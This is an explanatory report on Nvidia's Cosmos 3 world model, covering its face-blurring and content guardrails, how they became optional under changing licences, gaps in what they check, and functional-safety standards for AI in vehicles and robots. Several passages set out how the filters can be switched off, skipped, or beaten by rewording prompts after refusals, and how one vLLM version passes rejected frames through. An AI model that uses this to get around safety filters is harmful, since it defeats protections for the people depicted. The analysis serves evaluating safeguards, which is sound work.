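The filter pixelates faces in the model's output, but it does not change what data Nvidia collected or what the model learned from it. The training data listed in the model card for Cosmos 3 includes 340 million samples of YouTube video. For one set of 208,000 images, used to teach the reasoning part of the model to locate pedestrians, Nvidia blurred identifying details before annotators saw them. But to teach the model to generate speech, it selected 6 million clips in which a face is visible and the lips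 match the sound. When the filter is on, it covers the face in any close-up with 25 blocks of colour, which hides the lip movements the model learned to generate.

Other developers blur faces earlier, in the training data. *CityRAG* (2026) describes a model that generates video of real cities and was trained on Street View images in which faces and number plates were already blurred. Its developers never had access to the originals. They concede that blurring cannot remove all sensitive information, but a model trained on few clear faces has little to reproduce.

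The people in uploaded pictures and videos have the most at stake. Suppose a developer gives Cosmos a dashcam image of a real pedestrian and asks it to continue the scene. Nvidia states on GitHub that the guardrails "blur faces in generated output", and in its documentation that post-Guard is applied to all frames that Cosmos models generate. RetinaFace cannot distinguish a real pedestrian from an invented one, so it should treat this face like any other. But on the Cosmos 3 model card, Nvidia warns that if an uploaded image or video includes people, the result "will not blur or maintain proportions of image subjects included".

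Nvidia does not explain the discrepancy. The card may describe only the model, which does no blurring itself because the filter is separate software that users can switch off. Or the warning may be standard wording, which is made more likely by Nvidia's use of the same sentence on the card of a model that outputs only text.

Developers should not rely on the face-blurring filter to protect real people. Pre-Guard checks only text, so the documented guardrail doesn't check an uploaded picture for faces before the model uses it. Even if the output is blurred, the uploaded file still shows the faces. Blurring faces in the footage before uploading it avoids both problems.

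### Whether blurring reduces bias

Nvidia's second reason is that blurring generated faces reduces potential bias by age, gender, race and ethnicity in the output. This is plausible, since a model trained on the videos cannot learn to associate particular facial features with particular behaviour if those features are blurred.

But the face is only one clue to who someone is. A grid of 25 blocks keeps the approximate colours of a face, so skin tone largely survives. Hair, hands, clothing, height and build mostly remain visible too. The filter also doesn't change who appears in the videos or what they do. If Cosmos put mostly adult men in its warehouses, a person detector trained on the clips would have few examples of women to learn from. Blurring could make the imbalance harder to notice, because software that estimates age or sex often works from the face.

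Nvidia gives no measurements to support the claim. It could test it by training one pedestrian detector on blurred generated clips and another on the same clips without the blur, then comparing how often each detector misses children or people with darker skin.

### What blurred faces cost the models trained on them

A car or robot trained on filtered Cosmos video learns from pixelated faces, but the people it meets will have clear ones. Hidden faces make little difference to general image recognition. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) obscured the faces in a large collection of pictures, mostly of objects and animals, and trained several neural networks on them. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0%, and what the networks had learned was just as useful for four other tasks.

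Tasks that involve people are a harder test. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, blurred either the faces or the whole bodies of people in three training sets. They trained each model three times and tested it on the original, clear pictures. Cityscapes and BDD100K consist of street scenes, and the models had to find and outline each person. COCO consists of everyday photographs, and there the task was to locate keypoints such as eyes, shoulders and knees. The scores are average precision for people, in per cent:

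| Training set | People with a detectable face | Clear pictures | Faces blurred | Bodies blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 2.1 |
| BDD100K | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 0.5 |
| COCO (keypoints) | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 4.4 |

Face blurring barely lowered scores on the street scenes, where few faces are large enough to detect, but it lowered the COCO score by 11.7 points. The COCO model became worse at finding people as well as at locating their eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it had learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person, which does not work on clear pictures. They saw a similar drop when they trained a model to outline people in COCO, so the size of the faces probably matters more than the task.

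If this carries over to Cosmos, the filter should do little harm to a car's ability to detect distant pedestrians, because it doesn't pixelate their faces. It could do more harm to a robot such as Digit, which works near people. At two metres, a face in a 1,280-pixel-wide frame with a 90-degree view is about 51 pixels wide, so the filter pixelates it. Adding real footage with clear faces to the training data would presumably reduce the harm.

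Hukkelås and Lindseth used a Gaussian blur, whereas Nvidia pixelates faces. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022) tested pixelation on COCO and found that it also greatly affected keypoint training. The effect of anonymization also depends on the type of network. In the Cityscapes experiments of *LDFA* (2023), Gaussian blur harmed Mask2Former, a transformer-based model, more than it harmed PSPNet, while cropping harmed PSPNet more.

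Blurring faces in training pictures also affects image generators. In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023), researchers trained a generator called OASIS on pictures with blurred faces and measured how well its output matched the requested layout. Compared with the published results for clear pictures, the score fell by 5.0 points on a version of COCO but by only 0.4 on Cityscapes, whose street scenes were again the least affected.

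None of these experiments measured how well a model predicts gaze or intention, the tasks where the face may matter most. Drivers often look at a pedestrian's head and eyes to judge whether the person has noticed the car. The nearest evidence comes from Buettner and colleagues, who ran pose-estimation software on driving images before and after blurring the heads. Blurring changed the estimated head direction by a median of 5.4 degrees in their own recordings and 9.9 degrees in PP4AV, so a model could still tell roughly which way someone was facing. But the software mostly failed to locate the eyes, nose and ears. Measured against its own results on the clear images, its average precision on these points was 22.1% in their recordings and 11.7% in PP4AV.

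Replacing the blurred heads with synthetic faces in the same pose raised these figures to 69.7% and 54.2%, but made people slightly easier to re-identify. In the researchers' own recordings, 6.2% of faces were matched instead of 4.0%. That may be a good trade for footage of real people, but blurring an invented pedestrian loses the same information without protecting anyone.

### What still identifies a person

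Even a perfect face filter would hide only part of a real person's identity in video. People can often recognise someone they know by build, clothing or walk, and software can use the same clues. Hukkelås and Lindseth therefore consider whole-body anonymisation more effective for privacy, but in their experiments blurring the body left models almost unable to detect people. Realistic synthetic bodies did better, scoring 20.3 on Cityscapes, compared with 35.0 for clear pictures. They stress that none of the methods they tested guarantees privacy.

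In traffic scenes, a number plate can identify a car's owner even when no face is visible. Buettner and colleagues cover both plates and faces, and both are also covered in the images prepared for *CityRAG*. Nvidia's documentation lists no filter for number plates.

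## How the Cosmos guardrail went from compulsory to optional

When Nvidia released Cosmos in January 2025, it gave users no way to turn the filters off, and under the licence anyone who disabled them lost the right to use the model. Cosmos 3 still runs the guardrail by default, but Nvidia's instructions explain how to turn it off, and the licence doesn't mention it. The change took about 17 months:

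| Date | Software | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | First Cosmos models: no off switch | Disabling the guardrail ends the user's rights |
| 11 June 2025 | Cosmos-Predict2: a setting turns off the prompt checks | Unchanged |
| 24 October 2025 | | Rights end only if the user puts no similar guardrail in its place |
| 2 April 2026 | | Nvidia's new general licence has no guardrail condition |
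| 31 May 2026 | Cosmos 3: a setting turns off the guardrail | OpenMDW-1.1, which has no guardrail condition |

### The switch came before the licence changed

In its documentation for the first release, Nvidia described the guardrail as built into the generation software and said it "cannot be disabled". Under the models' licence, the NVIDIA Open Model License, a user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail. Nvidia repeated this rule as an "Important Note" in the model card *Cosmos-Predict1* and kept it in the April 2025 version of the licence.

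Nvidia released Cosmos-Predict2 on 11 June 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). The guardrail checks prompts by default, but the manual, *Predict2 Model Reference*, lists a setting that turns these checks off. In a later edition, *Model Reference*, one of Nvidia's own examples generates a long video of a forklift in a warehouse with the guardrail turned off.

For several months, Nvidia's software included a switch whose use could end a user's licence, if the licence is read literally. Nvidia's card for the Transfer model describes all Cosmos world foundation models as covered by the Open Model License, so the licence presumably applied to Predict2. It contained no exception for the switch, though a user could have argued that Nvidia permitted its use by documenting it. The same version of the documentation that lists the switch still includes the words "cannot be disabled", but that sentence names only the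 original guardrail and so may be a leftover.

In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) relaxed the rule so that users lost their rights only if they removed a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This may let a developer of fall detectors replace the standard filter with one that accepts pictures of injured people. But the licence does not define "substantially similar", and a filter that accepts what the original blocks might not qualify.

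Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026), a new general licence released that April, has no guardrail condition and omits an earlier requirement to follow Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms. Cosmos 3 uses another organisation's licence, but Nvidia had already dropped the guardrail condition from its own, so the change was not just a side effect of adopting someone else's text.

### What OpenMDW-1.1 requires

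OpenMDW-1.1 comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects. On 28 May 2026, the foundation announced that Nvidia would use OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases of Cosmos (Linux Foundation, 2026). Cosmos 3 followed three days later.

Dolan (2026), *For Approval*, contains the full text of the licence and submits it to the Open Source Initiative, which reviews open-source licences. The licence lets people use the model "without restriction". Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence and the existing copyright and origin notices. A user who sues someone, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, loses all rights to the model unless the other side sued first. The licence has no guardrail condition or list of forbidden uses, and it does not restrict what users do with the output.

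Dolan says that OpenMDW-1.1 meets the Open Source Definition, which requires a licence to allow modification and not to discriminate against fields of use. A ban on removing the guardrail would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to allow modification.

### Which terms apply to which part of Cosmos 3

Nvidia licenses the code, models, synthetic datasets and evaluation benchmark for Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, according to the technical report. The model card lists the same licence. But Nvidia's page for *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* still cites the Open Model License and warns that disabling a guardrail ends the user's rights.

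This warning is probably out of date, because its wording, like the description of Aegis on the same page, matches the card for the older Transfer model. The model card and technical report are better evidence of the terms for the published Cosmos 3 models. But the page also offers a hosted version and a download, and either could have its own terms, so a company should check the terms for the copy it uses.

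The filters have a different licence from the model. Cosmos 3 downloads them from the Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail repository, where Nvidia still applies the January 2025 licence with the strict rule. On the most natural reading, that licence covers only the repository's contents, so someone who turns the guardrail off in Cosmos 3 might lose the right to use the filters but would keep the right to use the model.

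This arrangement gives users a small incentive to do without the filters. To download them, users have to share contact information with Nvidia and accept the older licence. They can skip both steps by turning the filters off and running the model without them.

Nvidia has not published how many people leave the guardrail on. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, listed 474 monthly downloads for the guardrail and 135,135 for the largest Cosmos 3 model. The figures may be from different months, and many users may need only the model's text answers, which don't require the guardrail. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much video people generate without filters.

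### Why a downloaded filter depends on the user

A downloaded model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The filters are separate files, and a program runs them before and after the video model. Whoever controls the computer can replace this program with one that skips the filters.

This was already true of the first release, whose weights were also downloadable. "Cannot be disabled" could only mean that Nvidia's own program had no setting to turn the guardrail off. The documented setting in Cosmos 3 therefore makes little difference to a skilled person who wants to misuse the model, but more to people who would not have changed the program themselves.

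According to Nvidia's instructions for one type of server that runs Cosmos 3, the operator can turn the guardrail off for everyone, or a user can turn it off for a single request. A company that runs such a server for customers and wants every video filtered has to prevent them from turning the guardrail off.

### What Nvidia can do when it hosts the model

Nvidia also runs Cosmos models on its own computers. The user sends a prompt through a website or an online interface and receives the result, but never has access to the weights or the program around them. The page for the Cosmos 3 reasoner lists four controls that this makes possible:

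- Nvidia can verify accounts, which makes it harder to misuse the service anonymously.
- It can record activity and flag suspicious patterns.
- It can limit how many requests a user sends.
- It can have staff review questionable output, remove content and ban users.

Someone who wants videos of a real person being attacked can reword the prompt after each refusal. A filter judges each prompt separately, so one version may eventually get through. A hosted service can spot the pattern across many attempts and close the account, but nobody else sees the attempts when the model runs on a private computer.

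Nvidia presents the four controls as examples of what hosting allows and gives no figures for flagged accounts, bans or reviewed videos. The controls cannot stop a banned user from downloading the same model and running it elsewhere. Hardware is an obstacle to running the largest version of Cosmos 3, for which Nvidia recommends data-centre processors, but the middle version can run on a workstation and the smallest on a computer built into a robot.

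### Watermarks and notices

A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that identifies a video as AI-generated. Nvidia calls watermarking "crucial" for world models because it makes videos traceable and helps prevent misinformation. The company has worked with standards bodies on common methods and encourages developers to use open-source watermarking tools, but it regards watermarking as typically the user's responsibility.

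Leaving watermarks to users has the same weakness as an optional filter, since a person who wants to pass off a generated crash as real will not add one. Watermarks are more useful among honest users. If a carmaker discovers that a batch of generated clips shows cars stopping too quickly on wet roads, watermarks would help it find those clips in a training set that also contains real footage.

The change of licence removed another way to trace generated video. Under the older licence, anyone who used a Cosmos model or its output to train another AI model had to display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website or in the product's documentation. OpenMDW-1.1 has no such rule for output, so a company can train a driving model on Cosmos 3 video without saying so, unless a customer or regulator requires disclosure.

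### Arguments for and against an optional filter

Nvidia's documentation for Cosmos 3 does not explain why the guardrail became optional. The company does argue for downloadable models in general, because developers can adapt them to their own field, train them on private data and use them without paying for an online service. In *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), the Linux Foundation objects to model licences that exclude groups of users or kinds of use. Both arguments favour leaving decisions to the user, though neither is specifically about content filters.

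The filters also hinder some legitimate work. Someone developing a fall detector may need scenes that a violence filter rejects, and a researcher measuring false refusals has to compare results with the filters on and off. Face blurring can make training data worse for robots that work near people.

Another problem arises when developers make a long video in pieces. Nvidia's model card includes a robot example that uses the last frame of each piece as the starting picture for the next. The guardrail is on in this example, so if it pixelated a face in the last frame, the next piece would start from the pixelated face. Pixelating faces once, in the finished video, would avoid this.

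One main argument against making the guardrail optional is that it allows misuse. With the guardrail off, someone can upload a photograph of a real person and generate a video in which the face is not blurred. The other main argument comes from Nvidia. Once people download a model, the company has "less visibility into how or where Cosmos is deployed" and fewer opportunities to enforce its policies, so preventing misuse is left to users, including those who intend it.

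The older licence did little to stop such people, because Nvidia could rarely know that they had broken it. It probably had more effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. For them, the October 2025 wording was better than either the strict rule or no rule, because they could replace a filter that didn't suit their work but could not just remove it. Its vagueness was a drawback, and a clearer version could have listed the kinds of content that any replacement had to block. With Cosmos 3, Nvidia still tells users to implement guardrails, but the licence no longer requires them.

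Keeping the guardrail on by default still protects people who never change the settings from unsafe material they did not ask for, as long as the filters recognise it.

### What the guardrail checks in Cosmos 3

Cosmos 3 can produce sound, text and robot actions as well as video, but the documented checks cover only prompts and video frames. vLLM, an open-source project whose software can run Cosmos 3 on a server, includes a file that connects the model to the guardrail. The file has a function for checking prompts and another for processing video frames, but none for sound or actions. It also specifies Qwen3Guard as the text classifier, which matches Nvidia's August 2026 overview rather than the page that still describes Aegis.

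| Output or input | Check described by Nvidia | In the vLLM file |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Blocklist and text classifier | Both present |
| Faces in generated frames | Blurring | On by default |
| Unsafe content in generated frames | Video content safety filter | Not on by default |
| Generated sound | None documented | No function for it |
| Robot or vehicle actions | None documented | No function for it |
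| Text from the reasoner | None documented | Not covered, because the file is for the generator |

The third row is the most surprising. Nvidia's August overview lists the video content safety filter among the parts that are on by default, but according to a comment in the vLLM file, face blurring is the only video module that is. Even turning the content filter on would not block a video, because the filter returns no frames when it rejects one, and the vLLM code then passes on the original frames. This applies to one version of the vLLM file, and later versions, Nvidia's own software and its hosted service may work differently. But a developer who relies on the content filter should test whether it stops an unsafe video.

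The prompt check offers some indirect protection against harmful audio. If a user requests a threatening speech, the text classifier may reject the prompt before the model generates anything. But if a harmless prompt leads to threatening speech, no documented filter checks the audio.

The reasoner, which answers questions about pictures and videos, can run without the video generator. Nvidia states in its June 2026 instructions that the generator requires the guardrail, but describes none for the reasoner. The page for the hosted reasoner describes the guardrail at length, though mostly as a system for screening video, which the reasoner doesn't produce. Nvidia may check the reasoner's text on its own servers without documenting it, but a developer who runs the model elsewhere can't assume that the text is checked.

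In the vLLM version, the Cosmos 3 guardrail checks the written instruction and blurs faces in any video that comes with the actions, but it does not check the numbers that describe the movements. A developer could assume that it does, because the model card's example requests involving robot and vehicle actions have the guardrail turned on.

A content filter would be poorly suited to checking them anyway. An instruction to move a gripper 30 cm to the left is harmless when the table is empty and dangerous when someone's hand is there. To tell the difference, a system needs to know the robot's speed and strength and where people are at that moment. The model card therefore calls for "external constraints" on robots that use the model.

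### What remains when the filters are off

Nvidia also tries to keep harmful material out of the training data. This filtering affects the model's weights, so turning off the guardrail does not undo it. A model that has seen few examples of something is usually worse at generating it.

Nvidia describes several methods for screening the training data for Cosmos 3, which consists of 1.3 billion items from 393 datasets. To find child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, it calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file and checks it against databases of known images. This works well for known images but cannot identify new ones. Nvidia uses classifiers to look for explicit sexual content, hate speech, violence and weapons, and keyword searches to look for threats, criminal plans and self-harm in text. It also considers where the data came from and looks for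 unusual items. People review some of the datasets.

Nvidia also screens the robotics and driving data for invalid movements and unsafe control sequences. This screening and the benchmark and red-team tests of the trained model are among the few documented safety measures in Cosmos 3 that deal directly with actions. But Nvidia does not define an unsafe sequence, and the same movement can be safe in one recording and dangerous in another. A robot can also face a situation that was not in the recordings.

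Nvidia publishes no figures for how much material these methods removed or missed, and it acknowledges that no filtering at this scale can guarantee complete removal. Users can also reverse the effect through further training. Nvidia provides recipes for training Cosmos 3 further, and OpenMDW-1.1 allows users to do so with any data they have the right to use. This lets developers add the accident footage that a fall detector needs, but it also lets users add back material that Nvidia removed.

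## What functional-safety standards require of a system that contains AI

The Cosmos guardrail cannot detect whether a movement will hurt someone. Engineers who build machines that could hurt people follow functional-safety standards, mainly IEC 61508 for industrial electronic safety systems and ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles. The committees wrote both standards with conventional software in mind, and several newer documents are meant to extend the method to AI.

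### From a hazard to an integrity level

Both standards require much the same procedure. Engineers list the hazards and set a safety goal for each, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". They assign each goal an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. They then design the system to that level, verify it by analysis and testing, and assess every later change before releasing it. Machine learning makes changes hard to control, because retraining a network to fix one mistake can alter its behaviour in other situations.

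IEC 61508 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the order as safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. For a robot arm, a motor too weak to injure anyone is better than a sensor that stops the arm, and the sensor is better than a warning label. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and the warnings on the Cosmos 3 model card belong to the third.

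ISO 26262 grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to be fatal), exposure from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10% of operating time), and controllability from C0 (easily avoided) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an ASIL from A to D, or into QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is zero, adding the digits gives the same result: a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

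Here is how the ratings might look for a car that brakes when nothing is in its way:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a motorway, with a car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| The same, but with a limit on braking force that gives the driver behind more time | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Full braking at 30 km/h in town | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |

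The ratings are judgements, and two carmakers can disagree about how closely other drivers follow. The safety goal takes the highest level assigned to any situation, so it would be ASIL D without the limit on braking force. A company could be tempted to describe situations so narrowly that each one looks rare, such as an icy motorway with a lorry ten metres behind, but ISO 26262 warns against this.

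Removing the driver raises some of the levels. If an ordinary car's automatic braking fails to react to a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, which could justify a C2. In a driverless car, nobody can brake, so the same failure becomes a C3 and the required level rises by one.

### How a car can miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken

A car might fail to brake for a pedestrian because a memory chip wears out and corrupts a number. This is a random hardware fault. Engineers can use data on similar components to estimate how often such faults occur, and they can add circuits that detect them.

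The car might also fail to brake because a programmer confused metres with feet. This is a systematic fault, and every car with the same software has it. Replacing a part doesn't help, because only a change to the design or manufacturing process removes the fault. According to TR 5469, safety engineers concentrated on random faults when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and shifted towards systematic faults as software took over those functions.

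But a car can also miss a pedestrian when every chip and line of code works as specified. For example, someone in a dark raincoat might push a bicycle across the road at dusk. If the detection network was trained on few such pictures, it might give the object a 30% chance of being a person. Software set to brake at 50% would then let the car drive on. The mistake is in the network's weights, and nobody can check millions of them against a written description of what a pedestrian looks like.

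Functional safety, the older discipline, does not easily cover this kind of failure. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the IEC 61508 definition of functional safety as the part of safety that "depends on the correct functioning" of the protective systems. In the raincoat example, those systems functioned correctly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

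Under ISO 21448, engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to harm. For a known harmful scenario, they can improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by not letting it drive in heavy rain. They look for unknown harmful scenarios through varied testing and reports from the road. Generated video can help with scenarios someone has already thought of, but it is less useful for those nobody has.

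Lowering the braking threshold from 50% to 20% would save the pedestrian in the raincoat, but it would also make the car brake for more shadows and plastic bags. Unintended braking is the ASIL D hazard from the table. A SOTIF problem therefore often involves two conflicting safety goals. No choice of threshold removes both risks, though a better detector or a second sensor might.

The boundary between a misjudgement and a systematic fault isn't always clear. Suppose a car brakes too late because it learned from Cosmos clips with the wrong stopping distances. That sounds like a systematic fault, because someone made a mistake during development and retraining on better clips would correct it. But the finished car works as trained, which suggests a misjudgement. The classification can determine which standard an engineer turns to.

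### Why testing alone cannot show a low enough failure rate

For safety functions that work continuously or are needed often, IEC 61508 ties each SIL to a limit on dangerous failures per hour. SIL 2 requires a rate below 10⁻⁶, or one in a million hours, and SIL 3 a rate below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults from component data. For systematic faults, they generally follow prescribed methods of specification, review and testing instead of calculating a rate, and these methods become stricter as the SIL rises.

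Neither approach covers a neural network that misjudges a scene, because no component is wearing out and there is no complete specification to review the network against. The obvious alternative is to run the system for a long time and count its failures.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a T so long that a system with that rate would get through it without failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

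T ≈ 3 / λ

By the statistical rule of three, demonstrating SIL 3 takes 3 / 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours of operation without a dangerous failure. One machine running day and night would need about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
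| 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

The calculation that makes SIL 2 look feasible with a large fleet depends on favorable assumptions. It assumes that test conditions resemble later use, so test hours from a thousand robots in one warehouse provide little evidence about another warehouse with different lighting. It also assumes no dangerous failures, and a single one raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If developers retrain the network during the test, the earlier hours tested a different system, and reusing them requires an argument that the change did no harm.

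Simulation can add driving hours, but generating the video takes a lot of computing. At the speed of the largest Cosmos 3 model, a thousand machines with eight H200 processors each would take about 24 years to produce 30 million hours from one camera. Those hours would count only if the car failed as often in the generated world as in the real one. Simulation is more useful for concentrating tests on difficult scenes.

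A less demanding target appears in a project, led jointly by experts from China and the United States, for an international standard on AI in vehicles. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute gives the maximum failure rate for autonomous driving as one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios. The rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is a thousand times the SIL 3 limit. At that rate, a million cars each driving an hour a day would have 100 incidents daily. Li does not define an incident. The rate may be reasonable if incidents include every time the system cannot continue and stops safely, but it would be very lax as a limit on dangerous failures.

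### How redundancy reduces what the AI has to prove

Engineers rarely rely on one complicated component to reach 10⁻⁷ by itself. They add a second one that can prevent an accident when the first fails. For example, a simple program might use radar to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, calculate the car's stopping distance and apply the brakes if the driving model has not done so soon enough.

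Say that the driving model would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours if nothing checked it, and that the radar monitor fails to prevent one such collision in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

By the rule of three, testers can now check the driving model with 30,000 failure-free hours and the monitor with 3,000 staged emergencies without a miss. This is feasible, since a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would finish the first test in a month. Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower than 95%, because either test could mislead.

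The weak point is the assumption that the driving model and the monitor fail independently. If 5% of the model's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a power fault or spray that blocks both sensors, those errors alone cause 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. That is fifty times the SIL 3 limit and five times the SIL 2 limit. A better monitor would not help, because the monitor isn't working when these errors happen. The rate can stay below 10⁻⁷ only if shared causes account for less than 0.1% of the model's errors, and showing that requires a careful search for everything the model and the monitor share.

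Training data can also be a shared cause of failure. If developers trained both the driving model and a learned monitor on the same generated clips, both could wrongly predict that a car will stop in 14 metres on a wet road. A monitor that calculates stopping distance from measured tyre grip would not inherit this mistake.

ISO 26262 lets engineers split one demanding requirement between independent parts, for example by replacing an ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B. Nvidia advertises pairs of different processors on its robot computer, IGX Thor, for this purpose, along with hardware features that stop a fault in one part from spreading to another. But if both processors run the same neural network on the same picture, they will make the same mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian. Protecting against such mistakes requires a different method or sensor. According to Nvidia's *Robotaxi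 and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks" in its vehicle program.

A monitor can also check whether the AI's input resembles its training data, as the one in Halos for Robotics does. If the lights in a warehouse dim, for example, the robot can slow down or stop before the AI makes a mistake.

People are a less dependable safeguard than they seem. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it is going unusually slowly, without noticing the black ice that the car is responding to.

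### What the newer documents on AI add

TR 5469 appeared in January 2024. Some functional-safety standards forbid AI outright, according to the report, and the mature ones give no rules for using it. The report therefore offers a way to sort the cases. One scale describes what the AI is used for:

- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, as when a network decides whether to brake.
- Level B covers AI used only to develop such a system.
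- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by making emergencies more frequent.
- Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two.

The other scale describes how well engineers can check the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. One product can contain several classes. The code libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

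The combination of class and level matters most for large models. TR 5469 offers no accepted route for Class III technology at levels A to C, leaving only level D. A developer who cannot explain or verify a model therefore has to build a safety function that the model cannot interfere with. At levels A to C, the report also allows AI to learn only during development. A network that keeps learning in use drifts from the behaviour engineers tested.

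The classification is helpful, but it leaves open the hardest part, which is how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, calls this "an open question". Class II depends on the answer, since someone has to decide when the additional methods are good enough.

TR 5469 also contains no requirements, as the certification company exida (2025) points out. A product therefore cannot strictly pass or fail it, though an inspector can use it as a guide. Nvidia nevertheless lists it among the "rigorous standards" against which its laboratory will check Agility's robot, Digit.

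ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it with the existing standards. The specification was still a draft in 2026. The comment period for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, and Nvidia still called the specification "upcoming" in June. exida expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to also turn the material from TR 5469 into requirements.

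The drafters have had to decide how much to require of AI that reduces risk by less than SIL 1. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, took part in the work. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) writes that some people want light rules for such systems, but that developers who feed data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour" should still have to manage requirements and versions and prove that the concept is sound. He adds that engineers who use AI for safety today would have to justify the risk after an accident, but one day they may have to justify not using it.

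ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in series-production vehicles. It covers all three causes of a missed pedestrian: hardware faults, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which include misjudgements by a working network. It also describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a vehicle is safe. It has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, which is a significant gap for developers who train a car's AI on Cosmos video.

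ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO now plans a full standard under the same number. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for two parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements, including a life cycle for AI safety. Both projects are at an early stage.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It doesn't prescribe particular sensors or tests. "We're not standardizing the product", its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, told Mobility Engineering Technology in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." The first edition appeared in April 2020. The third edition, which is still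 current, added lorries, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

In a safety case for the pedestrian example, the claim might be that the car, driving at up to 30 km/h, avoids hitting people who step out on wet streets. The argument would be that the car detects them early enough and that a separate monitor brakes if it doesn't. The evidence would include detection rates at dusk, braking tests on a wet track and an analysis of what could disable both the detector and the monitor. Safety cases suit AI well because each claim can rest on whatever evidence is available. They also depend heavily on the reviewer to notice missing evidence, such as the lack of any test with a person pushing a bicycle.

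The draft ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers walking and balancing robots, whether or not they contain AI. Stopping is the usual safe state for a machine, but a robot on two legs may fall over when its power is cut. According to ISO's proposal for the standard, the rules for driverless trucks exclude such machines, and those for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. The draft applies to workplaces closed to the general public, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home. It has reached the committee stage, and a second part will deal with how companies put the robots to use.

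| Document | Status in late 2026 | Role that Nvidia reports |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, guidance only | Led the project |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Leads the project |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, full standard begun | None in the sources cited here |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | None in the sources cited here |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Contributes |

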